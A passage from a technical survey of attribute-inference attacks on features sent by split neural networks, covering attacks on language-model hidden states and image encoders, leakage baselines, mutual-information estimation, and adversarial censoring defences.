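The participation ratio (PR) is roughly the number of directions that matter. With eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1, it is 1.04, because one direction accounts for nearly all of the total. Removing that direction raises it to 2. The attack rescales the ratio to (PR − 1)/(*d* − 1), which runs from 0 to 1, and removes the fewest directions needed to reach a set threshold. If no removal reaches the threshold, the attack uses the one that comes closest.

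The second obstacle is that language models split uncommon words into several tokens. The models in the study split "Amoxicillin" into "Am", "oxic" and "illin", none of which refers to the drug on its own. IR-AIA averages the three hidden states to get one vector for the candidate and removes the same directions from it. It then slides a three-token window along the prompt, averages the hidden states at each position, and records the highest cosine similarity with the candidate. For a one-token candidate, the window is one token wide. The attack selects the candidate with the highest score.

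Lyu and colleagues tested the attack on two sizes of GPT, with 12 and 36 layers, and on Qwen3-4B, which also has 36 layers but splits words differently. The candidates were reviewers' countries in Skytrax airline reviews, drug names in US prescription records (CMS), and Articles of law in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR). The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of records whose highest-scoring candidate was correct.

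| Model | Dataset | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-small (layers 2, 6, 10) | Skytrax | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.535 |
| | CMS | 0.821 | 0.926 | 0.937 |
| | ECHR | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.507 |
| GPT-large (layers 6, 18, 30) | Skytrax | 0.980 | 0.899 | 0.737 |
| | CMS | 0.663 | 0.958 | 0.997 |
| | ECHR | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.901 |
| Qwen3-4B (layers 6, 18, 30) | Skytrax | 0.808 | 0.232 | 0.828 |
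| | CMS | 0.832 | 0.642 | 0.990 |
| | ECHR | 0.789 | 0.451 | 0.578 |

Skytrax and CMS each had ten equally common candidates, so a random guess would score about 0.1. The best scores were 0.980 for countries and 0.997 for drugs, both with GPT-large, though the appendix gives 1.000 for the same drug experiment. Drug names were easiest to find in the late layers of all three models, and countries in the early layers of both GPT models but not of Qwen3-4B. No choice of layer would have protected all three kinds of word. The middle layers of Qwen3-4B came closest, but a low score there shows only that this matching method worked poorly, and a trained classifier might still have found the word.

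The small differences in the table may mean little. Lyu and colleagues describe sampling 100 records for each of the ten candidates, which would make 1,000 per dataset. But every top-1 accuracy in their appendix is a multiple of 1/99 for Skytrax and of 1/95 for CMS. This suggests that each score was computed from fewer than 100 records, so one record would change it by about a percentage point.

The best ECHR result, 0.986, is also harder to interpret because the study does not give the number of candidate Articles or how often each occurred. If most judgments concerned one Article, always guessing that Article would score well. AUROC is less sensitive to this imbalance, and it was only about 0.8 in both experiments that reached 0.986, compared with 0.99 for the best results on the other datasets.

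Removing the dominant directions is essential. Without that step, accuracy for drugs in GPT-large fell to 0.105, no better than guessing. Without the sliding window, accuracy fell to 0.716 for drugs but only from 0.980 to 0.939 for countries, probably because country names split into fewer tokens.

The attributes that IR-AIA infers are words or legal Articles from a list the observer drew up in advance. The attack finds the place in the prompt that resembles one of them, which is closer to searching for a word than to inferring a trait such as race or gender from a photograph. A successful search can still do harm, because a patient's prescription record, for example, reveals something about their health. But the results do not show that the attack could infer an illness from a prompt that never names it or its treatment, or a writer's gender from their style. The attack also always returns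 a candidate from the list, even if the prompt contains none of them, so an observer would need another way to recognise a false match.

Lyu and colleagues tested one defence, DP-Forward, which adds random noise to the hidden states. They applied it at four strengths to GPT-large on the prescription records. With more noise, the attack's accuracy fell towards that of random guessing, but the model's accuracy on its intended task also dropped sharply, and no setting gave both privacy and good performance. They take this as a sign that noise is poorly suited to the problem. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because the intended task was to classify records by the same eight drug names that the observer was looking for. A fair test would need a task whose label is not the private attribute.

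### Turning image features into captions

Images have no tokens to match against a list, but an observer can train a model to describe them. *CapRecover* (Xiu and Zhang, 2025) generates a caption from a picture's features without rebuilding the picture. Xiu and Zhang argue that images reconstructed from features are often too blurry to show what is happening, and that many attackers care more about the content than the pixels.

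CapRecover first converts the features into a vector of fixed length. A small network called a Q-Former then translates this vector into a form that a language model can use to write the caption. Xiu and Zhang kept the language model fixed and trained only the parts before it. This training is still supervised and needs pictures paired with captions, but nobody has to label the pictures for race, illness or any other attribute. Large collections of captioned photographs are public, and the main experiment used 30,000 from the COCO dataset and a single graphics card.

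Xiu and Zhang scored each caption by embedding it and a human caption of the same photograph, and counted a success if the cosine similarity was above 0.7. On COCO, the success rate was 84% with features from a version of CLIP, 77% with features from ResNet-50, and less than 3% with features from either of two MobileNets, which are compact encoders designed for phones. The best result on a smaller dataset, Flickr8K, was 22%. CapRecover can also predict an image's category if a simple classifier replaces the language model. With features from CLIP, it chose the right category out of ten for 92.7% of images in CIFAR-10, and out of 200 for 72.6% of images in TinyImageNet.

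Scores based on shared wording are less reliable. One of them, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the human caption's word sequence reappears in the generated caption, and Xiu and Zhang treat anything above 0.3 as moderate success. The MobileNet captions scored 0.31 on COCO although almost none were close in meaning, so stock phrases can apparently produce a score that high.

Captions were better when generated from later layers. With ResNet-50, the share of generated words that matched the human caption rose from 24% after the first block of layers to 62% after the fourth and 70% at the final output. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, while later ones respond to objects and people. Running more of the network on the device makes a picture harder to rebuild, but it could therefore also make the picture's content easier to describe.

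Xiu and Zhang also propose a defence in which the device adds random noise to the output of each layer and subtracts it at the next. They describe the subtraction as happening before the device transmits anything, so an eavesdropper or the server would receive the same features as without the defence. The noise could still hinder malware that reads the phone's memory between layers.

### Attributes nobody listed

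In the standard attack, the observer has to choose in advance which attributes to look for. A classifier for race, for example, can't detect a wheelchair in the room. *What Do Neighbors Know?* (Sun, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVEAL, an attack that generates candidate attributes itself.

The observer first runs a public collection of captioned photographs through the encoder and stores the resulting feature vectors. When it intercepts a victim's vector, it finds the three most similar stored vectors and uses a large language model to generate a possible shared attribute from their captions. If all three captions mention sofas and carpets, the attribute might be "living room". The observer then uses the model to generate keywords for and against this attribute, and labels the whole collection automatically with them.

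Some suggestions would follow from the task label alone, as "fur" does from "dog". REVEAL therefore estimates two probabilities from similar photographs in the collection: the chance of the attribute *S* given only the task label, *q*(*S*|*y*), and the chance given the features as well, *q*(*S*|*z*, *y*). It measures the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If 20% of dog pictures show a living room, and the features raise the estimate for this picture to 80%, the divergence is

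0.8 log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits.

REVEAL keeps only attributes for which this figure is large, both in itself and relative to what the task label already reveals.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on 160 synthetic images, each with a main object, two lesser objects and a background. The main object was the task label, and an attack succeeded if it found at least one of the other three elements. The success rate ranged from 7.5% for the smallest MobileNet to 40% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. A separate vision-language model checked the proposed attributes against the images and judged between 69% and 98% of them to be present, depending on the encoder.

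These rates are modest, and they come from artificial pictures with a simple, fixed structure. The lowest rates are hard to judge because Sun and colleagues do not report how often three randomly chosen captions would have led to a correct suggestion. The choice of language model made a large difference. With features from ResNet-50, the success rate was 14% using GPT-4o-mini and 31% using GPT-5.4, so better models may infer more from the same features. Using more neighbours did not help, because the additional neighbours' captions had less in common with the victim's picture. With 20 neighbours instead of three, the share of proposed attributes that were actually in the picture fell from 76% to 36%.

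REVEAL can find only what the captions mention and what the encoder groups together. It is more useful as a warning about defences that protect a fixed list of attributes, since an observer can look for attributes outside that list.

### Encoders built to leak

All of these attacks exploit information that training left in the features by accident, but a supplier could also put it there on purpose. In *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021) trained classifiers of face photographs that performed their stated task accurately while secretly encoding a second attribute in their outputs. Broadly, the training rewards the network both for predicting the task label and for making the private attribute easy for the supplier to decode. The supplier has everything the standard attack requires, because it owns the encoder and can label its own training data.

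An observer may not need internal features to infer the attribute. Suppose a gender classifier runs entirely on the user's phone and sends back only its score. It could label women of one race "woman" with a confidence of 0.95 and women of another with 0.75. Both labels are correct and neither score looks suspicious, but an observer who knows the pattern can infer race from the score. Malekzadeh and colleagues found such classifiers difficult to tell apart from ordinary ones, even for a user who can inspect the whole network.

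If the phone sent only "woman" or "man", the supplier could not signal anything else without getting some answers wrong. In split inference, the phone cannot send only the answer, because the server needs the features to compute it. A dishonest supplier has much more room to hide an attribute in a vector of 64 numbers than in a single score.

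## How leakage is measured

An attack's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, the accuracy of guessing without the features. Song and Shmatikov's observer could tell whether two faces came from the same photo 88% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have been right 68.5% of the time. The observer could name the right person out of 500 only 34% of the time, but an observer without the features would have been right just 1.4% of the time. The photo attack was therefore more accurate but improved less on its baseline. Researchers use several baselines, and the same attack can look serious or harmless depending on which one they choose.

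### Four baselines

The majority baseline is the simplest. It suits an eavesdropper who knows only how common each value of the attribute is.

The *label-only* baseline, which Stadler and colleagues call fundamental leakage, is the best guess of the private attribute from the task label alone. Comparing an attack with this baseline shows how much the encoded features leak beyond what the task itself reveals. In *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, Jeremy Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, proposes an encoding method called VEIL and attacks it on eight datasets. The attack found statistically significant leakage on two of them. It beat the study's baseline by 35 percentage points at inferring whether a handwritten digit was odd, and by 40 points at inferring whether a clothing item was an upper-body garment. In both datasets, the task label (the digit or the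 type of garment) determines the private attribute, so an observer with only that label would have been right every time. Neither result therefore shows that VEIL leaks more than its task requires.

In statistics, *imputation* means filling in a missing value from known ones. As a baseline, it is the best guess from facts the observer already has. Suppose a server can guess ethnicity correctly for 80% of its users from their names and addresses, while an attack on the features alone is right for 75%. If the most common ethnicity covers 60% of users, the attack beats the majority baseline but not imputation. The features might still add information, so the fair test gives the observer the names, addresses and features together. If accuracy then rises to 84%, the features contributed four percentage points.

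*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, recommends as a general rule that evaluators compare the same attacker with and without the extra signal, holding its background knowledge and number of queries fixed. Many of the surveyed studies also changed the attack's method when they added the signal, which makes it hard to tell how much the signal itself contributed.

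The fourth comparison runs the same attack on the raw input, which sets a ceiling because the best possible observer can't learn more from the features than from the photograph they came from. Song and Shmatikov's observer inferred race from the features of UTKFace photographs with 62% accuracy. If a classifier given the photographs themselves reached 65%, the encoder would have removed almost nothing, whereas 95% would mean it had removed a lot. Their table of results doesn't include the accuracy on raw photographs, so it shows that race leaks but not how much information about race the gender training discarded.

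An attack on the raw input can also fall short of the ceiling if the observer has little data. With limited data, Song and Raghunathan's observer identified authors better from sentence embeddings than from the words. A fair raw-input attack needs a network with as much prior training as the encoder.

### Attacks that only match imputation

The strongest case for the imputation baseline comes from research on training data, where "attribute inference" means using a trained model to work out a missing field in a training record. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) used US census and Texas hospital records to compare such attacks with a neural network that predicted the missing field from the other fields, without using the trained model. Imputation beat three of the attacks, and in three of the four settings even always guessing the most common value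 beat them. The best attack multiplied imputation's probabilities by the model's confidence and did about as well as imputation alone.

Another of the paper's attacks reads the model's internal activations, which makes it the closest of them to an attack on intercepted features. It finds the ten units whose activations correlate most strongly with the attribute and takes a weighted average of those activations. In one test, each attacker had to pick the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 candidates. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic. The table gives the share of correct picks.

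| Records the attacker starts with | Imputation | Attack on the model's outputs | Attack on internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the differences between the attack and imputation were within the variation between runs, so access to the model added nothing measurable. With 50 records, imputation did worse than picking patients at random, while the attack on activations was still right half the time. So imputation may match the attack only when the attacker already knows the population well.

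Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, take this objection further. Mehnaz had co-designed one of the attacks that did worse than imputation. They argue that imputation does well in experiments because experimenters give it data that closely resembles the target population. In their test on census records, 52% of the target records had the sensitive value. When only 10% or 20% of the attacker's records had it, imputation did worse than two attacks that queried the model, each of which was about 70% accurate. This held for every dataset size they tried, from 100 to 5,000 records.

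Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, argue for using the strongest baseline available, even if no real attacker could compute it. If 98% of construction workers are men, an attack that guesses their sex with 98% accuracy has revealed nothing about any of them. Compared with a weak baseline, the attack would still appear to leak information. Francis and Wagner also examine a well-known attack on a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attack's advantage was 22% over guessing from how common each value was, but only 3% over the same attack on patients outside the training data. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), a study of synthetic data, similarly includes a baseline classifier trained on separate data that the attacker never uses.

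These positions answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Francis and Wagner ask whether including people in a released dataset harms them, so they don't count anything an outsider could learn from everyone else's records. Kabir and colleagues ask what a real attacker gains. The second question matters more for transmitted features, since they come from the user's own photograph or message. If the server learns a user's ethnicity from these features, it makes little difference to the user that a better-informed stranger could have guessed it. The imputation baseline should therefore use the facts a realistic observer would have, and the evaluator should state them.

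### Inference gain

Even with a good baseline, the result depends on how the evaluator compares the two scores. Stadler and colleagues use the ratio. They define the *inference gain* as

log₂ (accuracy of the best guess using *z* / accuracy of the best guess without *z*),

so each bit means that the features have doubled the observer's accuracy. Applied to three of Song and Shmatikov's experiments, it reverses the order that raw accuracy suggests.

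| Private attribute | Observer's accuracy | Majority baseline | Difference | Inference gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two faces come from one photo | 87.95% | 68.50% | 19 points | 0.36 bits |
| Race (UTKFace) | 62.18% | 42.52% | 20 points | 0.55 bits |
| Identity (FaceScrub) | 33.65% | 1.42% | 32 points | 4.57 bits |

The features made the observer about 24 times as likely to name the right person, but only 1.5 times as likely to name the right race. When leakage is measured as the gain in percentage points, identity leaked only about 1.6 times as much as race.

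This contrast is partly due to the large number of possible identities. The gain can't exceed log₂(1/baseline), which is 1.23 bits for race and 6.14 bits for identity. As a share of these maximums, identity still leaked more than race (74% versus 44%), but by a smaller margin.

Stadler and colleagues also define the gain beyond the task label, which compares an observer who uses both *y* and *z* with the best guess from *y* alone, rather than with the majority guess. For FaceScrub, an observer who knew only the gender could be right at most 2.84% of the time. The gain beyond the label is therefore at least log₂(33.65/2.84) = 3.57 bits, so gender accounts for at most one of the 4.57 bits gained over the majority guess.

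These definitions assume the best possible observer. Song and Shmatikov's trained classifiers may have missed some of the information, so, sampling error aside, the figures above are lower bounds on the leakage.

Inference gain can also miss real leaks about rare attributes because it depends on accuracy. In the earlier example, 5% of an app's users have a medical condition, and a certain feature pattern raises a user's chance of having it to about 32%. Since that is still below half, the observer's best guess for everyone remains "healthy". Its accuracy is 95% with or without the features, so the gain is zero. Yet an insurer could use a list of people who are six times as likely as average to be ill. Jayaraman and Evans score only the attacker's most confident picks for this reason. AUROC would also detect the leak.

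### Why mutual information is hard to estimate

Mutual information reflects any change in the observer's probabilities, including the rise from 5% to 32%. But calculating it requires those probabilities, and a dataset of photographs has far too few examples to estimate them by counting. UTKFace, for example, has about 23,000 photographs. If an encoder gives each one a different vector, counting how often each photograph and vector occur together gives log₂ 23,000 ≈ 14.5 bits. This estimate is the same for every such encoder because it depends only on the number of photographs.

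*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (MINE) avoids counting by training a network, called a critic, to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. The critic *T* gives a score to an input and a feature vector. Training adjusts it to maximise

*L* = E[*T*(*x*, *z*)] − ln E[exp *T*(*x*, *z*′)],

where E means the average, *z* is the vector that belongs to *x*, and *z*′ is the vector of another input chosen at random. *L* can never exceed the true mutual information. (Because of the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

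Some evaluators have taken a value near zero as evidence that little leaks. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, give a simple counterexample. Let *x* be one of 256 equally likely symbols, and let the device send it unchanged, so that *z* = *x*. The features carry the full 8 bits. A critic that has learned nothing and scores every pair 0 gives

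*L* = 0 − ln 1 = 0.

Now suppose the critic has learned to score matching pairs 5 and all others 0. One random pair in 256 matches by chance, so

*L* = 5 − ln((e⁵ + 255)/256) ≈ 4.55 nats, or 6.6 bits.

The device sends the same thing in both cases, and only the critic has improved. If the averages are exact, a reading of 6.6 bits proves that at least 6.6 bits leak, but a reading of zero doesn't rule out leakage. Politis and Pappas point out that a second estimator of the same kind doesn't help, because combining two lower bounds doesn't give an upper bound.

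Real estimates are less trustworthy still, because the averages come from a limited sample. In *Contrastive Learning and Adversarial Disentanglement for Privacy-Aware Task-Oriented Semantic Communication*, Erak, Alhussein and Tong (2024) note that different papers have reported widely different values of *I*(*ẑ*;*x*) for the same method. They find that MINE varies a lot between runs, needs careful tuning and works poorly on high-dimensional features. *I*(*z*;*s*) is easier to estimate, since *s* usually has only a few values and an ordinary classifier that outputs probabilities can supply the estimate. But this estimate is also a lower bound, and a weak classifier will make it too low.

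### The Information Retention Index and other reconstruction scores

Erak and colleagues propose the *Information Retention Index* as a substitute for *I*(*ẑ*;*x*). To compare encoders, they freeze each one and train a decoder to rebuild images from its features, using the same decoder design, training images and number of passes through the data each time. They then compare the rebuilt test images with the originals using the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which combines brightness, contrast and structure into a score between −1 and 1, with identical images scoring 1. The encoder's index is the SSIM that its decoder achieves.

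Across different levels of encoder compression, the index followed the same trend as MINE and fluctuated much less between runs, so it is a practical way to rank image encoders. But it doesn't convert into bits, and a weak decoder lowers it just as a weak critic lowers MINE's estimate.

The index also predicted attribute inference well in their experiments. The images were digits and items of clothing on coloured backgrounds, and the observer tried to infer the background colour. On both datasets, ranking the eight encoders by the index gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the observer's accuracy. For digits, the highest index was 0.61, with colour inferred correctly 79% of the time, and the lowest was 0.01, with 14%. (The last figure is probably close to guessing, because that encoder compressed its input so heavily that the receiver recognised only 11% of the digits.)

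Background colour is an especially favourable attribute for such a test because it covers much of the image, so a decoder that gets it wrong can't produce a good copy. For an attribute that affects only a few pixels, the two rankings could disagree completely, in which case a low index gives no assurance that the attribute is protected. The earlier encoder that sends one private bit out of 1,000 is an example.

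In the VEIL experiments, Samuelson ran the attribute attack and also trained eight decoders to rebuild the original records. None of the decoders did significantly better than a baseline that always output the average record, which Samuelson takes as support for the claim that an attacker couldn't rebuild the records from VEIL's vectors. On the clothing images, however, the attribute attack identified upper-body garments almost perfectly. About 40% of the items were upper-body garments, so always answering "no" would be right about 60% of the time, and the attack's 40-point margin over that implies an accuracy of nearly 100%.

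The attribute result also casts doubt on the decoder. A decoder can beat the average-image baseline using only whether an item is an upper-body garment, by outputting the average upper-body garment if it is and the average of all other items if it isn't. This decoder did far worse than the baseline, which it could have matched by ignoring the features. It did almost as badly on a version of the data protected in a different way. The most likely explanation is that its training failed, so its poor reconstructions are weak evidence about VEIL.

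### Checking that the attack works

An attack may fail because the features are safe or because the attack is poor. The attack's score alone doesn't show which, so an evaluator has to test the attack as well as the encoder.

Many defences train the encoder until a simulated attacker can no longer infer the attribute. That attacker's failure is weak evidence, because the encoder may have learned only to avoid the patterns that attacker uses. The evaluator should freeze the finished encoder and train a new attacker on its features, as a real observer would. Politis and Pappas cite an experiment on FaceScrub in which adapting the attack to the defence raised the measured leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59.

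Measured leakage also depends on the type of attacker. Song and Shmatikov inferred attributes from supposedly protected features far more accurately than an earlier study had. They explain that the earlier study tested its encoder with logistic regression, a weaker model than the network the encoder had trained against. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, a small neural network could predict race from features on which some simpler classifiers failed. An evaluator who tries several kinds of attacker should report the most accurate attacker's result, since a real observer could use that kind.

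Two controls show whether an attack is working properly. A *positive control* runs the attack on features known to leak, such as those from the same encoder without the defence. If the attack fails there, its failure on the protected features is not evidence that the defence works. A *shuffled-label control* randomly reassigns the attribute values among the records, which destroys any real connection with the features, and repeats the attack. A score well above guessing then points to an error in the experiment.

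Politis and Pappas applied these standards to earlier experiments on language models split between a client and a server. One set of experiments covered 19 configurations and required 24 *probes*, small attack models that each test for one kind of information in one of the signals exchanged. Only four probes passed their controls, so low scores from the other 20 could not show that any configuration was private. The four that passed were still enough to find leaks in 13 of the 19 configurations. The other six configurations failed because the defence damaged the model's predictions or the server's part added too little.

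The four working probes read gradients, which the client and server exchange only during training, so the leaks they found are not direct evidence about features sent by a finished model. In another set of experiments, an indexing error paired each token's features with the next token's label. The researchers meant to test whether an observer could recover the current token, but they actually tested whether it could predict the next one. The probe still scored highly on its positive control, presumably because a language model's features help to predict the next token. A control can therefore confirm that a probe detects something without confirming that it detects the intended information.

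Strict rules can also obscure a leak. In a later pilot with rebuilt probes, an observer could estimate how much of a text was punctuation. The correlation between its estimates and the truth exceeded that of the shuffled-label control by 0.79 to 0.89, well above the researchers' limit of 0.02. Three of the seven configurations still received the overall verdict "undetermined" because some of the shuffled-label scores were slightly outside their permitted range. Politis and Pappas argue that evaluators should report each valid finding separately from the overall verdict.

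The reanalysis covers cases chosen after the results were known, all from one research programme with shared code and data. It therefore can't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

Samuelson's attribute test uses a stricter version of the shuffled-label control. It measures the attacker's advantage over a baseline that doesn't use the features, then repeats the attack many times with randomly shuffled labels. This gives a *p-value*, the share of runs, counting the real one, that do at least as well as the real attack. The smallest p-value in the results is 0.001, which is what 999 shufflings give if none does as well as the real attack.

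There was no comparable positive control, but Samuelson ran the same attack on data protected by differential privacy, a method that adds random noise. This partly fills the gap:

| Dataset | Advantage with noise | Advantage with VEIL |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings (E2006) | 12.0 points (p = 0.001) | 0.0 points (p = 1.000) |
| Mammograms (CBIS-DDSM) | 8.0 points (p = 0.001) | −0.6 points (p = 0.663) |
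| Songs (YearPredictionMSD) | 10.4 points (p = 0.001) | 9.4 points (p = 0.063) |
| Loan applications (Home Credit) | 0.0 points (p = 1.000) | 0.0 points (p = 1.000) |

The results for company filings and mammograms are the most favourable to VEIL, because the attack worked on the same records in another form. The attack never worked on the datasets of loan applications, house prices and credit card defaults, so those three results could reflect either a good encoder or an attack that was unable to find the attribute. For songs, Samuelson counts the loss of statistical significance in VEIL's favour, but the observer's advantage barely changed, and a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05 is poor evidence that a leak has gone.

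Even when an attack is well calibrated, its average success rate can hide differences between sessions or groups. In one experiment that Politis and Pappas reviewed, an eavesdropper recovered 3.7% of tokens overall, but 5.7% in the worst of three sessions. Kabir and colleagues varied how strongly a sensitive attribute correlated with the model's output among men and among women. Their attacks did well on whichever group had the stronger correlation and badly on the other.

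The people most at risk don't always belong to a group that an evaluator could name in advance. Francis and Wagner describe an analysis of US census data in which the attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% precision, but only for 0.3% of the population. An average over the whole population would hide this risk almost entirely. Francis and Wagner therefore have the attacker attach a confidence score to each guess. They report how often the guesses are right at different confidence levels and what share of people each level covers.

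## Training the encoder against a simulated attacker

Training an encoder only to predict a task label does not penalise it for keeping information about race or identity. *Censoring* adds that penalty. During training, engineers attach a second network to the features and train it to predict the private attribute, as an observer would. They train the encoder both to support the task and to make this simulated attacker fail. The phone later runs only the encoder, so the defence adds no traffic.

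Engineers have to choose which attributes to censor in advance and need training data labelled with them. Song and Shmatikov say every censoring method they know of has this limit. For example, censoring could not have removed race from the gender classifiers they trained on faces of a single race, because race never varied in the training data.

### The min-max objective

Censoring involves three networks. The encoder *E* turns the input into features *z*. From these, the task classifier *C* assigns a probability *p*(*y*|*z*) to the true task label, and the simulated attacker *D* assigns a probability *p*(*s*|*z*) to the true private attribute. Song and Shmatikov write the training objective as

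min over *E* and *C*, max over *D*, of the average of [γ ln *p*(*s*|*z*) − ln *p*(*y*|*z*)].

The attacker maximizes the expression by assigning a high probability to the true attribute. The encoder and the task classifier minimize it by raising the probability of the true label and lowering the attacker's probability for the true attribute. The weight γ controls the trade-off between task performance and resistance to the attacker.

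Suppose the classifier gives the correct gender a probability of 0.9, and the attacker gives the correct race 0.6. The encoder could change its features so that these fall to 0.85 and 0.4. With γ = 1, the expression goes from

ln 0.6 − ln 0.9 = −0.41 to ln 0.4 − ln 0.85 = −0.75,

so training favours the change. With γ = 0.1, it rises from 0.05 to 0.07, and training rejects the same change. The break-even weight is about 0.14.

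A round of training goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of photographs, labelled with both gender and race, through the encoder.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the attacker to predict race better from the features.
3. Hold the attacker fixed and adjust the encoder and task classifier to lower the whole expression.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

Designers can train the simulated attacker more often than the encoder. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) updates the attacker three times for each encoder update.

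*Gradient reversal* combines steps 2 and 3. Neural networks learn from gradients, which indicate how the error would change if each number changed slightly. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) inserts a layer between the encoder and the attacker. The layer passes features to the attacker unchanged but multiplies the gradient returning to the encoder by −λ, where λ has the same role as γ. If raising a feature would reduce the attacker's error, the reversed gradient makes the encoder lower that feature instead. The attacker still learns normally because its own gradients don't pass through the layer.

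Edwards and Storkey published an early version of this training, for fair classification and anonymous images, in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2016). Hamm (2017) treated it as a game between a data owner and an attacker and measured privacy by the attacker's expected error. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018) applied the idea to text features that an eavesdropper might intercept. DeepObfuscator then trained image encoders for smartphones against two simulated attackers, one inferring attributes and the other reconstructing the picture.

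### Seven censored encoders

Song and Shmatikov used γ = 1 to censor the encoders from their overlearning experiments. They then trained new attackers of the same design as the simulated attacker on the censored encoders' features. The table shows accuracy before and after censoring.

| Dataset | Task accuracy | Private attribute | Observer's accuracy | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 84.33% → 80.16% | Age | 32.52% → 32.00% | 16.00% |
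| UTKFace | 90.38% → 90.15% | Race | 62.18% → 53.28% | 42.52% |
| FaceScrub | 98.77% → 97.90% | Identity | 33.65% → 30.23% | 1.42% |
| Places365 | 91.41% → 90.84% | Type of scene | 31.03% → 12.56% | 1.37% |
| Twitter | 76.22% → 57.97% | Author | 38.46% → 34.27% | 6.93% |
| Yelp | 57.81% → 56.79% | Author | 33.09% → 27.32% | 15.88% |
| PIPA | 77.34% → 52.02% | Same photo | 87.95% → 69.96% | 68.50% |

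Censoring worked best on Places365, where the observer's accuracy fell by more than half and task accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. The observer was still nine times as likely to name the right scene as someone guessing the most common one. The leak, measured as inference gain, shrank from 4.5 bits to 3.2. On UTKFace, censoring removed 45% of the observer's advantage over the majority baseline with almost no loss in task accuracy.

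On FaceScrub it removed only 11%. Gender and identity may be harder to separate than indoor scenes and kitchens, since Song and Shmatikov found that the networks for these two face tasks resembled each other even in their upper layers. The worst tradeoff was on Twitter, where task performance fell by 18 points and the observer's by four. On PIPA it came closest to hiding the attribute completely, but the encoder also became much worse at recognising people, so the features may have contained less information overall.

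### Why a new attacker does better

Elazar and Goldberg compared the simulated attacker with a new one. Their network classified the sentiment of tweets as positive or negative. The private attribute was the tweet author's race. The dataset's race labels were inferred from location and from whether the words resembled African-American or Standard American English, so they partly measured dialect. Both the sentiment and race labels were evenly split, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

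Without a defence, an attacker inferred race from the features with 64.5% accuracy. After adversarial training, the simulated attacker's accuracy was 49.0%, close to guessing. But a new attacker with the same architecture reached 56.0% when trained and tested on the same tweets, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The gap between simulated and new attackers also appeared for other attributes. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the defence reduced a new attacker's accuracy on gender only from 60.1% to 58.5%, although the simulated attacker was again close to guessing.

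Suppose an encoder sends a single number, +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The simulated attacker learns the code, so the encoder swaps the signs. The attacker is then wrong every time until it adapts, and the encoder swaps them back. The attacker's accuracy may average near 50% over training, even though the number reveals the group exactly at every moment. Once training ends, the code stops changing, and a new attacker can learn it from a few examples.

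For the same reason, an accuracy well below 50% is as serious as one well above it, because an observer can reverse the answers. Some designs therefore reward the encoder for making the attacker uncertain instead of wrong. *InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) describes one that maximises the entropy of the attacker's prediction, which is highest when every answer has the same probability. This removes the incentive to swap signs, but the encoder still trains against one attacker, and a different attacker might find information that this one missed.

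Elazar and Goldberg did not fully explain the gap, but they ruled out one possible cause, that the encoder had learned to remove the attributes only from the tweets it trained on. They trained new attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3% across tasks and attributes, so the encoder had not fully removed the information from its training tweets either. Rare words were part of the problem, because they appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide them. Tweets whose authors' race the attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers disagreed.

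A bigger simulated attacker did not reliably help. For race in the sentiment experiment, none of the sizes from 500 to 8,000 hidden units beat the original 300. For age, a simulated attacker of 5,000 units left the attribute slightly easier to infer than no defence did (60.2% compared with 59.4%). Training against five attackers at once brought accuracy on race down to 54.8%, the best result for that task. But with five attackers, the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing for its first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned to classify sentiment.

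### When a stronger weight fails

Raising γ does not reliably reduce the leak that remains after censoring. When Song and Shmatikov tried higher values on FaceScrub and Twitter, performance on the task suffered, while the observer's accuracy fell only slightly or not at all. On UTKFace and Yelp, higher values made the observer more accurate. They suggest that the simulated attacker may come to dominate the training, making censoring counterproductive.

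When the adversarial weight γ is large, training most rewards changes that confuse the current attacker, whether or not they remove private information. In an experiment by Elazar and Goldberg, raising the weight, λ, from 1 to 3 increased a new attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 60.2%. At λ = 5, the sentiment classifier was right only half the time, which made it useless. For gender, a moderate increase to λ = 1.5 did help, reducing the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 54.9%. Engineers therefore have to tune the weight separately for each task and attribute, and check every setting with a new attacker.

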